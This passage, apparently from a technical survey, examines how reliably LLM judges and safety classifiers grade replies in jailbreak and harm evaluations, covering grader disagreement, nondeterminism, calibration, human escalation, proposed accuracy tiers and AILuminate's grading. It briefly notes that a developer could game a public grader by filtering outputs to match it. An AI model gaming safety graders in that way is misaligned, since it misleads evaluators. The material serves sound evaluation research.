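The *Coin Flip* graders are old compared with the models that companies now evaluate. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) uses eight LLM judges, including a more recent frontier model, Claude Opus 5. All eight graded the same two sets of 900 replies, one written by Qwen2.5-7B and the other by Gemma 3 12B, in response to 100 harmful requests presented in nine ways. The judges labeled each reply as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish.

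| Grader | Compliance, Qwen replies | Compliance, Gemma replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |
| People (weighted sample) | 27.1% | 28.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B never labelled a Gemma reply as compliant, yet it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study's reference grader, on 78% of the Gemma replies because most were refusals, which both graders recognised. The three smallest graders mostly labelled compliant replies as "evasion", especially when a harmful answer was written as fiction or a historical account. This resembles the effect of storytelling on the HarmBench classifier and the low sensitivity Gao found in small judges given a yes-or-no question.

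Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since gpt-oss-20b reported at least as much compliance as the larger gpt-oss model. Bin Safi notes that the graders that avoided the problem were either larger or wrote out some reasoning before the verdict. The study didn't test that explanation by changing how the small graders answered, and it didn't test dedicated classifiers.

Without the three smallest graders, the highest compliance rate was still 2.0 times the lowest on the first collection and 2.7 times on the second. The human figures suggest that even the better graders miss some harm, but these figures are imprecise. They come from 99 and 89 replies, which after weighting are only as informative as random samples of 59 and 33. The 95% intervals are about 17% to 40% and 16% to 45%, so Claude Opus 5's rates are compatible with both. Even a match with the overall human rate would not prove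 that Claude Opus 5 flagged the right replies. The study supports choosing a capable model over a small one as a judge, but it gives no usable sensitivity or specificity for Claude Opus 5.

### What agreement among graders is worth

Testers who lack human labels sometimes run several graders and trust the verdicts the graders agree on. As with human annotators, this helps only to the extent that the graders make different mistakes. If three graders are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

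Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with a concordance score. If a share $p$ of the graders labels an output harmful, the score is

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With four graders, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. The researchers averaged this agreement score over the replies to each request and compared it with the graders' accuracy. Agreement did not reliably predict correctness. On several requests, the four graders were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. The average of their numerical scores did not clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

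The filter again makes the result look worse than it would on an ordinary test, where graders agree correctly on large numbers of refusals. But there is good evidence that graders tend to make mistakes on the same replies. JudgeStressTest, one of the audit's two released datasets, contains 971 replies from the balanced set that at most one of the four graders judged correctly. If the four had guessed independently, there would have been about 858. To test whether such replies are also hard for other graders, the researchers left out one grader at a time and selected the replies that the other three had all got wrong. The remaining grader's accuracy on these fell as low as 17%. It would have stayed near its usual level of just over 50% if the graders' mistakes were independent.

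The other dataset, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests on which the graders were most accurate. Average accuracy on those is 70%, up from 57% on all 100 requests according to the text, or 53% according to a figure caption. The same labels were used to choose the requests and to measure the improvement, so some of the gain is probably luck. Even if the whole gain is real, 70% accuracy on balanced data is a J of only 0.40. Using only these requests also changes what a test measures, because a model might be safe on them and unsafe on the others.

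Bin Safi's data show that a badly chosen panel can do worse than its best member. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 152 of the Qwen replies compliant. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same label to 8 of these, Gemma 2 9B to 14 and Qwen3 8B to 53. Any majority of the three would have to include Llama or Gemma, so a majority vote could label at most 22 of the 152 compliant, fewer than Qwen3 8B did alone.

A panel of graders works better when its members have different weaknesses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose three judges for a panel partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions. This panel was less sensitive to style than their panels of large or small models, and its agreement with people was close to or better than that of the best single judge. Apologies in the replies and the order of the replies still affected its judgments. They chose the members using results from the same test, so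 the benefit might be smaller on a new one.

### Different verdicts on the same output

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same output even when the prompt and settings are unchanged. Much of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its grader without setting a temperature, so the provider used its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the grader gave some outputs near the pass/fail boundary their less common verdict up to about half the time.

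Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts more repeatable, but some still change between runs. In 690 calls across two providers, Tamba found that verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items changed even when the model was set to always pick its most likely next word. *Safer or Luckier?* reports that up to 5.7% of verdicts changed between runs at temperature zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which studies LLM judges more generally, lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One likely cause is that providers process requests in batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic and can change a close verdict.

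Some newer models can't be set to temperature zero. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting, according to Tamba. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of grading programming coursework, used GPT-5 models that require a temperature of at least 1. GPT-5 gave the same scores in all five runs for only 13% of students' work, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. That task uses detailed numerical marks, so the rates would differ for a harmful-or-safe label.

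Random changes matter less for an overall score than for a single verdict. In Bin Safi's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave conflicting labels over three calls on 12.1% of the Qwen replies, but the compliance rate stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%. A range this narrow is expected, because even if 108 of 900 verdicts were coin flips, the changes would mostly cancel and the rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points. The changes don't cancel when a single flag is enough to block a release or count an attack as successful. Taking a majority vote over repeated calls makes such a verdict more stable, but it doesn't correct the verdict on a reply that the grader consistently misreads.

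## Whether a grader's stated confidence can be trusted

Many graders attach a confidence to each verdict, such as "harmful, 97%". Most graders are right less often than their stated confidence implies, and the gap changes from one set of outputs to another. A tester therefore can't rely on that number to accept the confident verdicts and have people read only the doubtful ones, but it can still help the tester choose which outputs to check.

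### Where the number comes from

A grader built on a language model gives its verdict as a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every word it could produce next. The logits of the two labels, $z_{\text{safe}}$ and $z_{\text{unsafe}}$, give a probability:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

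Most dedicated classifiers built on language models report the probability of the more likely label as their confidence, so the confidence is never below 50%.

Providers of closed models often don't reveal the logits. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which studies ways to predict whether a safety filter's verdict is correct, left one group of methods out of its confidence tests for this reason. Without logits, a tester can ask an LLM judge to state its confidence as a number, or run the judge repeatedly and use the share of runs that agree. If seven runs in ten return "harmful", the confidence is 70%. This share can be 100% even when the verdict is wrong, because the judge may misread the reply the same way every time.

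### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of probability calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts verdicts with gold labels into bins by confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are correct. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

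Here is an invented example with 200 verdicts and three bins.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 40 | 60% | 26 (65%) | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 60 | 80% | 42 (70%) | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 90–100% | 100 | 97% | 82 (82%) | 15 points | 7.5 |

The ECE is 11.5%. The grader is overconfident in the upper two bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest, but ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. It also depends on how the verdicts are binned. With a single bin, the same verdicts would have an ECE of 9.5%, because the underconfident verdicts would offset some of the overconfident ones. A low ECE also doesn't make the scores useful, since this grader could get an ECE of zero by stating its overall accuracy, 75%, for every verdict.

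### How far off graders are

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test on safety labels, which ran nine dedicated classifiers on 12 datasets. Some datasets test whether a user's prompt is harmful, and others whether a model's reply is. The table gives results for five of the classifiers on four sets of replies. Its last column shows the effect of temperature scaling, a correction explained below.

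| Classifier | Average ECE | Lowest and highest | Average after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 11.4% | 7.7%, 17.7% | 14.5% |
| HarmBench (Mistral version) | 17.8% | 13.1%, 25.6% | 14.6% |
| WildGuard | 18.8% | 12.8%, 23.3% | 18.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0% | 11.1%, 32.3% | 22.0% |
| HarmBench (Llama 2 version) | 28.0% | 15.1%, 52.5% | 26.2% |

Both HarmBench classifiers did best on HarmBench's own replies. The 52.5% figure is for WildGuardTest, which includes harmless requests. The classifier's compliance rule may have led it to flag safe answers to those requests with high confidence.

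Overconfidence was common. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned a confidence above 90% to most of their verdicts on one set of prompts. But according to the appendix, MD-Judge and two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis Guard were not overconfident.

A classifier's confidence can depend more on the user's request than on the reply being graded. Liu and colleagues replaced replies with a single blank space, which is harmless whatever the user asked. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank reply a 63% chance of being safe when the request was harmless, and 16% when it was harmful.

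The classifiers' stated confidence was much less reliable when they judged jailbreak prompts than when they judged ordinary ones. Average expected calibration error (ECE) across the six classifiers that can judge prompts rose from 21% on ordinary prompts to 51% on jailbreaks. In a safety evaluation, however, classifiers judge replies to jailbreaks. Average ECE across all nine classifiers on that task was 20%, about the same as on ordinary replies.

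Liu and colleagues report that WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts but an ECE of 34.9%. If every prompt in the set is harmful, as HarmBench's requests are, that F1 means about 87% of the verdicts were right. Overconfidence could then account for at most about 13 points of the ECE, so most of it must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence.

ECE also varied with the model that wrote the replies. For the Mistral version of the HarmBench classifier, it ranged from 3.0% on replies from Qwen to 30.1% on replies from Solar. Some of this variation is chance, because the ten groups had only 33 to 69 replies each. On groups that small, even a perfectly calibrated grader could show an ECE of 10% to 15% if its confidences were spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

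Newer classifiers are still imperfectly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an expected calibration error of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.75% for the paper's own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, which measures how well the text fits each label instead of predicting the label directly. The paper used different test sets from Liu and colleagues, so we can't tell from these figures how much the field has improved.

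LLM judges can be much worse calibrated. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 14 of them in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. GPT-4o picked the right answer about half the time, no better than guessing. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 39% for stated confidence, 45% for token probabilities and 47% for agreement over ten runs. The best judge, Qwen3-235B, had an ECE of 12% for stated confidence. JudgeBench is deliberately hard and doesn't concern safety, so these figures probably overstate the error on ordinary safety replies, many of which are plain refusals.

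GPT-4.1 was less accurate than its stated confidence suggested. It stated more than 90% confidence on 38% of the pairs and was right on 83% of those. Lowering the cut-off to 85% nearly doubled the number of accepted verdicts, but the published figures imply that only about 54% of the added verdicts were right.

### Rescaling the confidence

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction for overconfidence. It divides the gap between the two logits by a constant $T$:

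$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, and 99% becomes 91%. The tester chooses the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled outputs. The verdicts and the ranking of outputs by confidence stay the same.

Liu and colleagues chose each classifier's $T$ on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to the other datasets. Average ECE on replies fell only from 21.3% to 19.8%. Eight of the nine classifiers improved, but MD-Judge, which hadn't been overconfident, got worse.

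Choosing $T$ on labelled examples from the same source as the test data worked better. On WildGuardTest's replies, the $T$ chosen on XSTest raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while one chosen on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data lowered it to 8.6%. Two corrections that need no labels did no better on replies. Contextual calibration measures a classifier's bias toward one label on a blank input and removes it. It raised the average ECE to 26.4%, although it helped five of the six classifiers that judged prompts. Batch calibration estimates the bias from a batch of unlabelled outputs, and it left the average almost unchanged.

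Unlabelled outputs can't guarantee a good correction. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes two hypothetical tasks that look identical without labels, but the answers are right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any method that uses only unlabelled outputs must give the same probability for both, so it is off by at least 25 points on at least one of them.

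They also tested 13 LLM judges on eight tasks, such as mathematics and summarising, to see whether a correction fitted on one task worked on another. In the main experiment, with eight small judges, a two-number correction called Platt scaling made the probabilities worse in 34% of transfers. Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task made them worse in 9%. That comparison overstates the benefit of new labels because it also changes the method. Temperature scaling fitted on the old task made the probabilities worse in only 13% of transfers. With the new labels, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was still 25%.

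Any cut-off needs to be set again after rescaling. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling but left the cut-off at 50%, the share of verdicts accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the overall penalty for errors and rejected cases rose.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

A tester can use a grader's confidence to choose which outputs people should read, even if the percentages are off, as long as confidence is higher on correct verdicts than on wrong ones. *CorrectGuard* found that on datasets unlike those used for training, even the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was 20.6%, but the confidence scores were still good at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones.

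The tester first uses outputs with gold labels to set a cut-off, which is the lowest confidence above which the grader is right often enough. In the test itself, the grader labels everything above the cut-off and people read the rest. In the three-bin example, the grader was wrong on 18% of the 100 verdicts above 90% confidence. That is under a limit of 20%, but with so few verdicts the true error rate could be as high as 24%, at a 90% confidence level.

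Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, build this uncertainty into the choice of cut-off. The tester picks a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and an acceptable chance of failure, $\delta$. The method starts with a cut-off near 100% and lowers it in steps. At each step, it calculates the highest disagreement rate that is still consistent with the labelled data, and it stops before that rate exceeds $\alpha$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the resulting cut-off $\lambda$ satisfies

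$$P(\text{grader agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The method can also start with a cheap judge and pass low-confidence cases to stronger ones, with a separate confidence cut-off for each judge. If the last judge's confidence is also below its cut-off, the method gives no verdict, and in a safety test a person would then read the output.

Jung and colleagues found that token probabilities and stated confidence were both overconfident, so they developed a measure called Simulated Annotators. It shows the judge a few past decisions from each of several annotators, asks it to predict each person's verdict and averages the probabilities. On one set of chatbot answers, this cut GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error from 22% to 9.5%. The guarantee doesn't need good probability calibration, but better confidence scores let the judge withhold fewer verdicts.

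The method was tested on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, $\delta$ of 10% and 500 labelled pairs. The experiment was repeated with 1,000 random divisions of the data.

| Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, every verdict | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, verdicts with at least 90% confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, cut-off from labels with no allowance for chance | 57.7% | 47.5% |
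| Full method with three judges | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The methods in the last two rows judged similar shares of the pairs, but only the full method met the target reliably. With that method, people would have to read 44% of the pairs.

The guarantee covers all accepted verdicts together, so when harm is rare, a grader that confidently labels everything safe would meet a 90% target. Safety testers need a stricter version, with separate cut-offs for "harmful" and "safe" verdicts and an error rate among accepted "safe" verdicts far below the expected rate of harmful outputs. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of accepted "safe" verdicts are wrong, they would need 460 labelled examples above the "safe" cut-off with no errors.

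### When the new outputs are different

The guarantee assumes that the labelled outputs and the new ones come from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting the cut-offs on chatbot answers from some models and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though with a target of 85% agreement, the share of pairs it judged fell from about 63% to 55%. The result is encouraging for testing a new model on familiar prompts, but the experiment didn't include new attacks or a new definition of harm.

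*Available Guardrails* (2026) reports a larger failure on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. The cut-off came from data in which about 6% of requests fell outside the assistant's scope. When that share rose to 30%, precision fell to 75%. Reweighting the data to match the new mix restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then accepted fewer than half of the requests.

Reweighting can't help if the outputs look the same but the right labels have changed, as they might under a new safety policy. In that case, the system in *Available Guardrails* needed fresh labels to restore precision, and it then accepted only about half as large a share of verdicts. With a larger change, it accepted none. Monitoring was too slow to protect cases the system had already handled. For a safety test, having people label a random sample of the accepted verdicts is a sensible check, because a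 grader may still give high confidence to outputs that confuse it in a new way.

### Three figures that look alike

"95% confidence" can describe a verdict or an interval, and readers may mistake either for the grader's accuracy. The table uses the grader from the audio experiments, but the confidence given for one verdict is invented.

| Figure | What it describes | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
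| Confidence in a verdict | One output | "Harmful, 97%" | Only the grader |
| Error rate | The grader on one kind of output | It labels 13.7% of safe replies harmful | Gold labels |
| Confidence interval | The score of one model | The corrected rate is between 2.0% and 12.3% | Graded outputs and gold labels |

A report can give a grader's average confidence, its measured error rate, or an interval on the raw score without giving the other two. A grader could average 97% confidence while being wrong on a quarter of its verdicts, and nobody would know without gold labels. A measured error rate doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, or how precisely the test measured a particular model. An interval on the raw score needs no gold labels, and it narrows as the tester grades more outputs, even if the grader makes the same mistake on all of them.

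## What minimum accuracy has been proposed and how to derive one

A grader's stated confidence can't replace its measured accuracy, so a tester has to set a minimum for measured accuracy. Published minimums range from 50% overall for internal research to 90% on harmful outputs and 90% on safe outputs. A minimum derived from what a particular decision requires can be quite different from any of these.

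### The Failure-First tiers

Failure-First, the project behind Wedd's preprint, proposes three tiers in a report on governing automated graders. The research tier covers internal work and academic papers, the benchmark tier covers published rankings and marketing claims, and the regulatory tier covers legal conformity assessments, workplace safety compliance and insurance underwriting.

| Tier | Minimum accuracy | Minimum kappa | Minimum labelled outputs | Correct verdicts at the minimum | Correct verdicts that would prove it |
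|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 50% | 0.20 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Benchmark | 70% | 0.40 | 50 | 35 | 41 |
| Regulatory | 85% | 0.60 | 100 | 85 | 92 |

The last column gives the smallest number of correct verdicts that would show, with 95% confidence, that the grader's true accuracy exceeds the minimum. This column isn't part of the proposal. Getting 85 right out of 100 isn't enough, because a grader with a true accuracy of 80% would get at least 85 right about 13% of the time.

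The report states that an AI agent wrote it and that human researchers should review it before it informs policy. Its evidence comes from the project's own graders, which had one to two billion parameters. One of them, Qwen3 1.7B, sorted records of attacks into five classes: compliance, partial compliance, refusal, hallucinated output and harmless query. When a person checked 20 of its verdicts, 3 were right. Another, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, was right on about 70% of 20 verdicts. The 50% minimum excludes Qwen3, and the 70% minimum is DeepSeek-R1's score. Failure-First set the top minimum above any accuracy it had measured, to signal that graders of this size need human oversight in regulatory work.

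A grader that scores 14 out of 20 could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The benchmark tier is based on such a score, so the grader behind it could fail the research tier or just reach the regulatory tier.

In a post about the Qwen audit, Failure-First lists 16 of the grader's mistakes. The grader labelled four refusals, five harmless exchanges and five incoherent replies as partial compliance, and one refusal and one incoherent reply as full compliance. If partial compliance counts as harmful, all 16 are false alarms. The audit is good evidence that this grader over-flags, but it shows very little about how much harm it misses.

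The Qwen grader's tendency to answer "partial" distorted published figures in both directions. On a set of multi-turn attacks, its verdicts put full compliance at 30% and full or partial compliance at 100%. After a second grader and a person regraded the replies, the figures were 65% and 85%. Their confidence intervals, 43% to 82% and 64% to 95%, are consistent with a sample of only 20.

Failure-First then stopped using graders with fewer than three billion parameters and began requiring human review of at least 20 verdicts whenever it changes a grader. Twenty reviewed verdicts are enough to catch a grader as bad as this one, but fewer than the 30 labels that the project's own lowest tier requires.

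### What passing a tier would show

The tiers set the same minimums for tasks with two labels and tasks with five. If the labels are equally common, guessing is right 50% of the time with two labels and 20% with five, so the research tier's 50% minimum is equal to chance with two labels but well above it with five. Five-label accuracy also counts mistakes that don't affect a safety score, such as confusing a refusal with a harmless exchange. In one comparison, two of the project's graders each produced an attack success rate of 72.4% on 58 scenarios but agreed on only 32% of the verdicts. Two graders that each flag 72.4% of outputs must agree on whether an output is harmful at least 45% of the time, so some of their disagreements must have been over finer distinctions.

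The kappa minimums partly fix this. On a two-label set with equal numbers of harmful and safe outputs, kappa equals twice the accuracy minus one. A minimum kappa of 0.20 therefore raises the research tier's effective minimum accuracy to 60%, or 18 correct verdicts out of 30. A grader that guessed at random would still pass about 18% of the time. The regulatory tier's minimum kappa of 0.60 corresponds to 80% accuracy on such a set, so it adds nothing to the 85% requirement.

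Overall accuracy can also hide missed harm. Failure-First warns that a grader could recognise every refusal, get 90% of compliant replies wrong, and still reach 70% accuracy. With two labels, that grader's kappa would be only about 0.13, so it would fail the benchmark tier. But a less extreme grader can meet the regulatory tier while missing half of the harmful outputs. If 20 of 100 outputs are harmful and a grader catches 10 of them with no false alarms, its accuracy is 90% and its kappa is 0.62. Failure-First requires testers to report precision and recall for each label and to state the direction of the errors, but it sets no minimum for either rate.

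The proposal also calls for at least two human annotators, or three in the regulatory tier, and treats a task as too ambiguous if the annotators' kappa is below the tier's minimum. WildGuardTest's annotators had a kappa of 0.50 when judging whether replies were harmful. Under this rule, labels of that quality couldn't support a regulatory assessment, however good the grader was.

A grader can also meet a tier on one set of outputs and miss it on another. Based on Gao's figures, the HarmBench classifier has an accuracy of 90% and a kappa of about 0.80 on its own validation set, which puts it in the regulatory tier. Its accuracy of 80.3% on JailMeter-Eva would put it in the benchmark tier, and it scored near chance in the *Coin Flip* audit, though only on replies that another grader had already flagged. A tier therefore means little unless the labelled outputs resemble the ones in the test.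 Failure-First recommends a new accuracy check after every 500 verdicts or every month, whichever comes first, but it would be more useful to check whenever a new target model or attack is introduced. On a test with 12,000 prompts, the 500-verdict rule would require 24 checks in a single run.

Failure-First says that no deployed grader meets its highest level of assurance. That level also requires an accredited laboratory and independence from the model's developer, so the claim doesn't conflict with the HarmBench classifier's accuracy. But the list supporting the claim is unreliable, because it says that JailbreakBench published no calibration data, although the JailbreakBench paper compared its graders with expert labels.

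Failure-First answers the objection that its thresholds are arbitrary by arguing that a wrong threshold can be corrected, while having none lets a grader with 15% accuracy be used in a regulatory submission. This is a good argument for some minimum, since any of the tiers would have excluded that grader, but a weaker one for these particular numbers. The DeepSeek grader, whose score set the benchmark minimum, labelled 12 of 39 harmless exchanges as full or partial compliance. At that rate, a benchmark could report that 31% of a model's outputs were harmful when none were. Failure-First acknowledges that its thresholds need broader study and don't come from an analysis of acceptable error rates.

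It also states that no regulatory framework or benchmark standard specifies a minimum accuracy for graders. The *Robust Assessment Standard* from MLCommons, which runs one of the largest public safety benchmarks, does refer to a minimum by describing its grader as having "acceptable accuracy", but it gives no figure.

### The 0.90 rule

People who build LLM judges for commercial products often set a separate minimum accuracy for each class. AI Eval, an add-on for the website software Drupal, marks a judge as trusted only if it agrees with people on at least 90% of the outputs they passed and at least 90% of those they failed. Drupal's *Trusting your judges* credits the rule to guidance from Hamel Husain, a consultant on AI evaluation, and to Shreya Shankar's work on validating judges. The rule counts a pass as "positive", while safety work usually counts a failure as positive, but this doesn't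 affect which judges qualify because both minimums are the same.

Husain's earlier guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* on hamel.dev, told builders to refine a judge until its agreement with a domain expert was acceptable. He later published the procedure with numbers, as a file of instructions for coding assistants. In the skills.sh copy, *Validate Evaluator* (2026), the builder starts with about 100 outputs labelled by an expert, half of them passes and half failures. The builder sets aside a small share for training and splits the rest evenly between development and testing. The builder then revises the judge until it agrees with the expert on more than 90% of passes and more than 90% of failures in the development set, runs it once on the test set, and uses the final error rates to correct later scores. SkillsMP's copy, also titled *Validate Evaluator*, gives 90% as the target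 and 80% as the minimum for both rates. git.cynarski.dev's *Validation* (2026), another guide to checking LLM judges, sets lower thresholds, asking for more than 80% accuracy overall and more than 70% on each class.

Separate minimums are useful because many judges make far more errors of one kind than of the other. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports a test in which language models checked feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most models approved nearly all of the good feedback but also much of the bad. Such a judge can have high overall accuracy when most items are good.

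AI Eval's rule is easy to pass by luck because it requires only ten distinct outputs of each class. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both classes would have about a 14% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right on each. With five attempts, each on new labels, its chance of passing at least once would be 53%. The software shows how many attempts a judge has had, which helps readers spot one that passed only after repeated attempts. It also withdraws the trusted status after 30 days by default, or sooner if someone changes the judge's model or prompt.

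A tester who adopts the 0.90 rule but skips the correction at the end of Husain's procedure could badly misjudge a fairly safe model.

### AILuminate's grades and the grader behind them

AILuminate, the safety benchmark from MLCommons, sets a minimum for the model being tested, not for the grader. According to MLCommons, the official version sends a chatbot 12,000 private prompts across 12 kinds of hazard and converts the share of violating responses into one of five grades.

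| Grade | Share of responses that the grader marks as violating |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

The top grade allows 12 flagged responses out of 12,000, or 0.1%. MLCommons had already used this limit in its April 2024 prototype, as AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reported. The other grades depend on a reference score, which is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

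*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons built its grader. The developers considered dedicated classifiers, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, and general-purpose models from the Llama and Mistral families. Two companies supplied human labels for several AI systems' responses to practice prompts, with each label decided by a majority of three raters. The developers used these labels to train some of the models further. They could trade missed harm against false alarms by adjusting a threshold on each model's uncertainty. A final rule combines the models' verdicts, and people check a small share of them.

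MLCommons keeps the exact models in its grader and the rule for combining their outputs secret. Otherwise a developer could use the same grader to block every chatbot response it would flag, and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

The developers chose the combining rule that gave the fewest missed violations and the most repeatable results. They reasoned that most tested models rarely produce violations, so the grader must catch the few that occur. The rule also produces more false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues call the false alarm rate high but don't give the figure in the text, and they name grader error as the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. A model's error band can span more than one grade.

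They argue that comparing models with a reference largely protects the grades, because the grader overstates harm in both. The arithmetic supports only part of this. Let $f$ be the false alarm rate, $\theta$ the model's true rate and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ the reference's. If the grader has the same error rates on both, the ratio behind the grade is

$$S^* = \frac{f + J\theta}{f + J\theta_{\text{ref}}}$$

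False alarms add the same amount to the top and bottom of the ratio, which pulls it towards 1. Suppose the grader catches all harm but has a false alarm rate of 10%, and the reference's true rate is 2%. A harmless model would get a ratio of 0.85, and a model with a true rate of 6% would get 1.31. Both would be graded Good, although the second is three times as harmful as the reference and should be graded Poor. The comparison prevents false alarms from lowering every model by a grade, but it also hides real differences.

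A harmless model can reach Very Good only if $f$ is no more than $J\theta_{\text{ref}}$. The original grader seems to have roughly met this condition on at least some models. SiliconANGLE's *MLCommons releases new AILuminate benchmark for measuring AI model safety* (2024) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the models graded Very Good, so false alarms on their responses can't have exceeded half of the reference's score.

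MLCommons did publish error rates for a later grader. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) introduced a draft benchmark that measures how much jailbreaks worsen a model's score. They needed a new grader because the original was designed for mostly safe responses and parts of it couldn't process some of the longer attack texts. They compared five candidates on 921 labelled items, which they had altered with each attack technique. The last three columns below are calculated from their results, for a model whose true rate is 20%.

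| Candidate | Harm missed | False alarms | Youden's J | Accuracy | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17.1% | 29.7% | 0.532 | 72.8% | 40.3% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.139 | 82.0% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 0.127 | 37.0% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 0.485 | 82.0% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 0.445 | 78.0% | 27.1% |

Goel and colleagues chose the first candidate because they consider missed harm worse than false alarms. They concede that its accuracy is below what they would accept in a finished benchmark, but argue that its verdicts are stable enough for grading relative to a reference. MLCommons says in its Q&A on the draft that the error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

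With these error rates, a perfectly safe model could get a Very Good jailbreak grade only if the reference's true rate were at least 56%. None of the 39 text models got better than Good. They may have been that vulnerable, but we can't tell from the grades, because a perfectly safe model would probably have received the same grade.

The published scores also suggest that the grader's error rates depend on the kind of prompt. On ordinary prompts, it marked an average of 20.1% of the 39 models' responses as violating. If its false alarm rate there had been 29.7%, as it was on the altered set, the average would have been about 29.7% even if every response were harmless. Its false alarm rate must therefore be lower on ordinary prompts. Some of the 19.8-point worsening that the benchmark attributes to jailbreaks could come from extra false alarms on responses to jailbreak prompts.

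### Working back from a decision

A tester can derive an accuracy requirement by deciding which models the evaluation should pass and which it should stop. AILuminate's top grade, for example, allows only 12 flagged responses out of 12,000. The HarmBench classifier has a specificity of 84% on its own validation set, and at that rate it would flag about 16% of a perfectly safe model's responses, or 1,920 out of 12,000.

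A harmless model would have at least a 95% chance of the top grade only if the grader's false alarm rate were no higher than about 0.064%, a specificity of 99.94%. The sensitivity requirement is much looser. If a model produced 24 violating responses, twice the limit, a grader with no false alarms would need a sensitivity of only about 70% to flag at least 13 of them, and so deny the top grade, 95% of the time. An overall accuracy requirement is useless here, because a grader that labelled every response safe would still be 99.8% accurate.

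Correcting the score afterwards can't make the weaker classifier usable, because the tester would have to know the classifier's false alarm rate to within a fraction of the 0.1% limit. Measuring a rate of 16% to within even 0.1 percentage points would take about 516,000 labelled safe outputs.

The same method works for a less extreme limit. Suppose a developer will release a model if the grader flags no more than 5% of its outputs. The developer wants to pass models with a true rate of 2% and stop those with a true rate of 10%. On average, this requires

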